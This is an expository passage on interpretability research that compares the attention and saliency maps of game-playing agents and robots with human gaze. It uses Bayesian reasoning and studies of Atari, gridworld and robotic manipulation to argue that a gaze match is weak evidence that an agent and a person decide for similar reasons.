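Layout accounts for more of the match with human gaze in some games than in others. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* measures predicted gaze on parts of the screen relative to random regions. In Enduro, a blob in the centre of the screen scored 5.05, higher than the 3.36 for the regions that best predicted people's own moves. In Freeway, the blob scored 1.68 and the regions scored 5.57, so a match with gaze is harder to get by accident in that game.

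Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change anyone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{similar} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{similar})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{similar})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different})}$$

"Similar" and "different" refer to the reasons behind the decisions. Suppose that similar reasons would produce a match 90% of the time. In a game with a single ball, which every competent player has to track, different reasons might produce one 75% of the time. The last ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2, and someone who gave similar reasons a 50% probability should raise it to about 55%. If the screen has five identical enemies, different reasons might lead the agent and the person to pick out the same one only 20% of the time. The ratio is then 4.5, and the probability rises from 50% to about 82%.

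These numbers are invented, but they can help researchers decide where to look for informative matches. Guo and colleagues point out that Atari players often focus on only a few of several identical-looking objects. If an agent focuses on the same few, that is better evidence than if the agent and the player both focus on the only moving object on the screen. It still doesn't show whether the agent is chasing an enemy or running from it. To find that out, researchers would have to move the enemy and check whether the agent and the person change their moves in the same way.

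### When the maps disagree

The reverse inference, from disagreement to a fault in the agent, treats human attention as the standard. But people look at some things because of what they knew before they started playing. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed the appearance of the game without changing its structure or its solution, and had 120 new people play each version without instructions:

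| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed, along with those for ladders and platforms | 20 | 40 |

The averages for the last version may understate its difficulty, because many people gave up before finishing.

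In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People therefore usually go to the key because they know what keys are for, which an agent with no prior knowledge has to learn through reward. Such an agent might learn a fixed route that passes through the key's position, without responding to the picture of the key. Its saliency map would disagree with human gaze, but it would still finish the level. This is a fault only if the agent will face levels where the key is somewhere else.

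Human attention would be a poor standard with the misleading pictures, because people who expect coins to be harmless have to unlearn that and an agent without expectations does not.

Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent only on a smaller game. Changing the game's textures increased people's playing time from about one minute to two, while the agent needed about 4 million actions to solve each version. This fits the idea that the agent had no prior knowledge to lose, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on the same features in both versions. The researchers recorded times, deaths and positions, not gaze, so any conclusion about attention is an inference.

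Differences in ability can also cause disagreement. In Enduro, people look further down the road than the area highlighted in the agent's map, possibly because they react more slowly and need earlier warning. An agent that reacts within a few frames has time to respond to the nearest car. Another possible cause is covert attention, which a gaze map leaves out.

Sometimes, though, the agent is at fault, as with the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle. Guo and colleagues recommend using disagreements to find hypotheses worth testing by changing the game, which seems right.

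### Attempts at a fairer comparison

*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* addresses the difference between what players look at and what influences their moves by making human and agent attention maps with the same procedure. For each of six games, the researchers trained one attention network on people's recorded moves and another on the moves of a strong agent. The attention network reads four frames and gives each cell of a 21-by-21 grid a weight between 0 and 1. A second network predicts the player's next move from the weighted image. A penalty keeps the average weight below a chosen limit, such as 5%, so the attention network has to keep the cells that help most with the prediction. During training, the researchers fill the hidden cells with material from another frame, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

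They also compared the maps on the same 1,024 frames, half from people's games and half from the agents'. This is fairer than giving each player different frames, but each attention network then processes 512 frames from a kind of play it was not trained on.

For the comparison with gaze, they combine the last 60 recorded gaze positions, which cover about three seconds. The weight of a position recorded $t$ seconds ago is

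$$w(t) = 1.1 - 10^{\,t/2.95 - 1}$$

The latest position has a weight of 1, one from 1.5 seconds ago has a weight of 0.78, and the oldest has a weight of 0.1. If a player checked a ghost a second ago and then looked away, that glance still counts. This partly solves the timing problem, although three seconds is too short for things like the number of lives left.

On average, people's maps matched gaze only slightly better than the agent's did, and in Space Invaders the agent's maps matched it better, scoring 3.98 against 3.34. Because an agent can score higher than people, a match with gaze does not measure how human a player's reasons are.

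The example maps are more informative than these averages. In Freeway, the maps from people's play mostly marked the chicken while it was waiting, and the road and cars ahead once it was crossing. The agent's maps marked the chicken and most of the cars all the time. This looks like a real difference in how people and the agent play, and a single similarity score would not show it.

The procedure still finds what predicts a move, which may not be what caused the move. The attention network also reads the whole frame before choosing which cells to keep, so its choice can carry information about the cells it hides. For example, it could uncover a patch on the left whenever the player was about to go left, and the second network could learn to predict the move from the patch's position. The researchers acknowledge that hidden cells can influence which cells the network keeps. They also removed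 the score displays, as Guo and colleagues did when they compared finished agents.

*CR-Eyes* changes the agent instead of the map. The agent sees one patch of the screen at a time and remembers the last four. At each step it chooses both a game action and the next patch, and large eye movements take more time and reduce its reward.

The length of the games had a large effect on the comparison with human gaze. Over whole games of Seaquest, people looked mostly at the centre of the screen, while the agent looked mostly at the upper left, where the submarine starts. The agent's games were much shorter, which could produce this difference even if both players looked in the same places at each step. For example, if both looked at the starting area for 100 steps and then at the centre, an agent that died at step 100 would have all the weight of its attention map on the starting area, while a person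 who played for 1,000 steps would have 10% there.

The researchers therefore cut the human games to the average length of the agent's. The paper describes the result inconsistently, in one place as systematic differences and in another as close alignment early in the game with slight divergence later. The example maps fit the second description better, but at particular moments the agent often attended to the wrong things. In one scene from Asterix, its character was in the top left corner while it attended to an empty area on the right.

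Cutting the games to the same length also limits the comparison to the opening, where players have less to disagree about. The people in the recordings scored 64,710 in Seaquest and the agent scored 68, so the comparison leaves out nearly everything that made the people good at the game.

Similar behaviour can have different reasons. People and the agent both rarely paused the game, but people mostly paused in complicated situations, while the agent mostly paused just before losing. The researchers had also tuned the penalties for pausing and for eye movements to match human data, so some of the similarity came from that tuning.

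A third approach describes both players with the same kind of cognitive model. Mitsopoulos and colleagues argued in 2021 that this gives researchers common terms for comparing an agent with its human user and finding where they diverge. The group's gridworld study from 2020, in which a player has to lure a predator away from a goal, did use human data. Mitsopoulos and colleagues recorded 500 games by the agent and 500 by an expert human player, with the human data coming from the researchers themselves. They loaded each set of games into a separate memory model and tested how well it predicted moves it had not seen:

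| | Person | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games in which the player reached the goal | 98% | 100% |
| Moves that the model predicted correctly | 75% | 85% |
| Games in which the model reached the goal | 94% | 94% |
| Usual approach before standing still | Straight towards the predator | Diagonal to the predator |

The recorded moves alone show that both players lured the predator by standing still but set this up differently. The salience scores could have helped explain why the players moved as they did, but the paper presents them only for the model of the agent. The researchers write that they expect similar scores for the person.

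Even similar scores would be weak evidence that the agent and the person chose their moves for similar reasons. Both models use the same eight numbers to describe a situation and the same formula to calculate salience, so if the agent and the person made identical moves in identical situations, their scores would be identical whatever their reasons. A difference in the scores would be more informative, provided it did not come from the quarter of human moves that the model got wrong.

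### Training on human gaze

Some researchers now train robots to match human gaze. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, work with networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Inside the network, the instruction assigns an attention weight to each patch of the image. The training loss, which the network learns to minimise, includes a penalty for weights that differ from human gaze:

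$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \ln \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

Here $L_{\text{action}}$ measures errors in the robot's movements, $G_j$ is the share of gaze on patch $j$, $S_j$ is the network's attention weight for that patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the match between gaze and attention gets. The sum is the KL divergence that Guo and colleagues used to compare maps.

The gaze data come from a separate network that predicts where a person would look, because robot datasets rarely include eye tracking. To check these predictions, Pani and Yang recorded where people looked while watching videos of the simulated tasks. The 64 patches people looked at most overlapped by 82.3% with the 64 where the network predicted the most gaze (the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set). These people were watching the robot, not controlling it, and might have looked at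 different things if they had been doing the task.

A small penalty for mismatches helped, and a large one did serious damage. These are the average success rates on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks:

| Weight of the gaze match, $\lambda$ | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 41.6% |

On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% at placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% at putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% at doing this with several cups. Not every task improved; in simulation, for example, success at picking an object from a cabinet drawer fell from 80% to 73.3%.

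Gaze can be useful for training, but the resulting match is almost no evidence about whether the robot decides like a person. The loss directly penalizes mismatches, so a match is likely whatever the robot's reasons are. In the earlier calculation, if a match has a probability of 0.98 with similar reasons and 0.97 with different ones, the ratio is 1.01 and the odds barely change. The penalty also applies only to the attention weights from the instruction to the image. The part of the network that produces movements can still use every patch, so it could rely on patches that people ignore.

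Training can improve a model's performance without making its reasons more human, so better performance does not close this gap. Sarch and colleagues ran a useful control with models that answer questions about images. When they shuffled the fixations between images before training the model that comments on every fixation, its match with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but its accuracy hardly changed (55.8% against 55.9%).

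Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the model that wrote the training examples could use gaze more selectively, skipping fixations and adding other locations. Training without gaze gave 64.2%. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, both versions reached 68.8%, but the one trained with gaze still matched people more closely (1.15 bits against 0.99). Equally accurate models can therefore differ in how closely they match human gaze.

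Robots can also benefit from more focused attention without any human gaze. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blurs parts of the camera image and measures how much worse a trained robot's predicted movements become. It then trains the robot to attend more to the parts that mattered most. On four high-precision tasks, such as plugging in a 24-pin connector, success rose from 77.0% to 91.5% over 200 attempts. The tasks and the robot's network differ from Pani and Yang's, so the gains are not directly comparable.

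Zhu and colleagues also had people mark the regions that mattered for each step, and used these marks only for testing. The share of the robot's attention on the marked regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. Because training did not use the marks, this match is better evidence that the robot came to focus on what people consider relevant than a match with gaze it was trained to copy. However, the result still only measures attention weights, and a robot that started with a bad shortcut could learn to focus on that shortcut more strongly. For a robot trained on gaze, a more independent test would be to move or replace the object that people look at and check whether the robot changes its movements as a person would.
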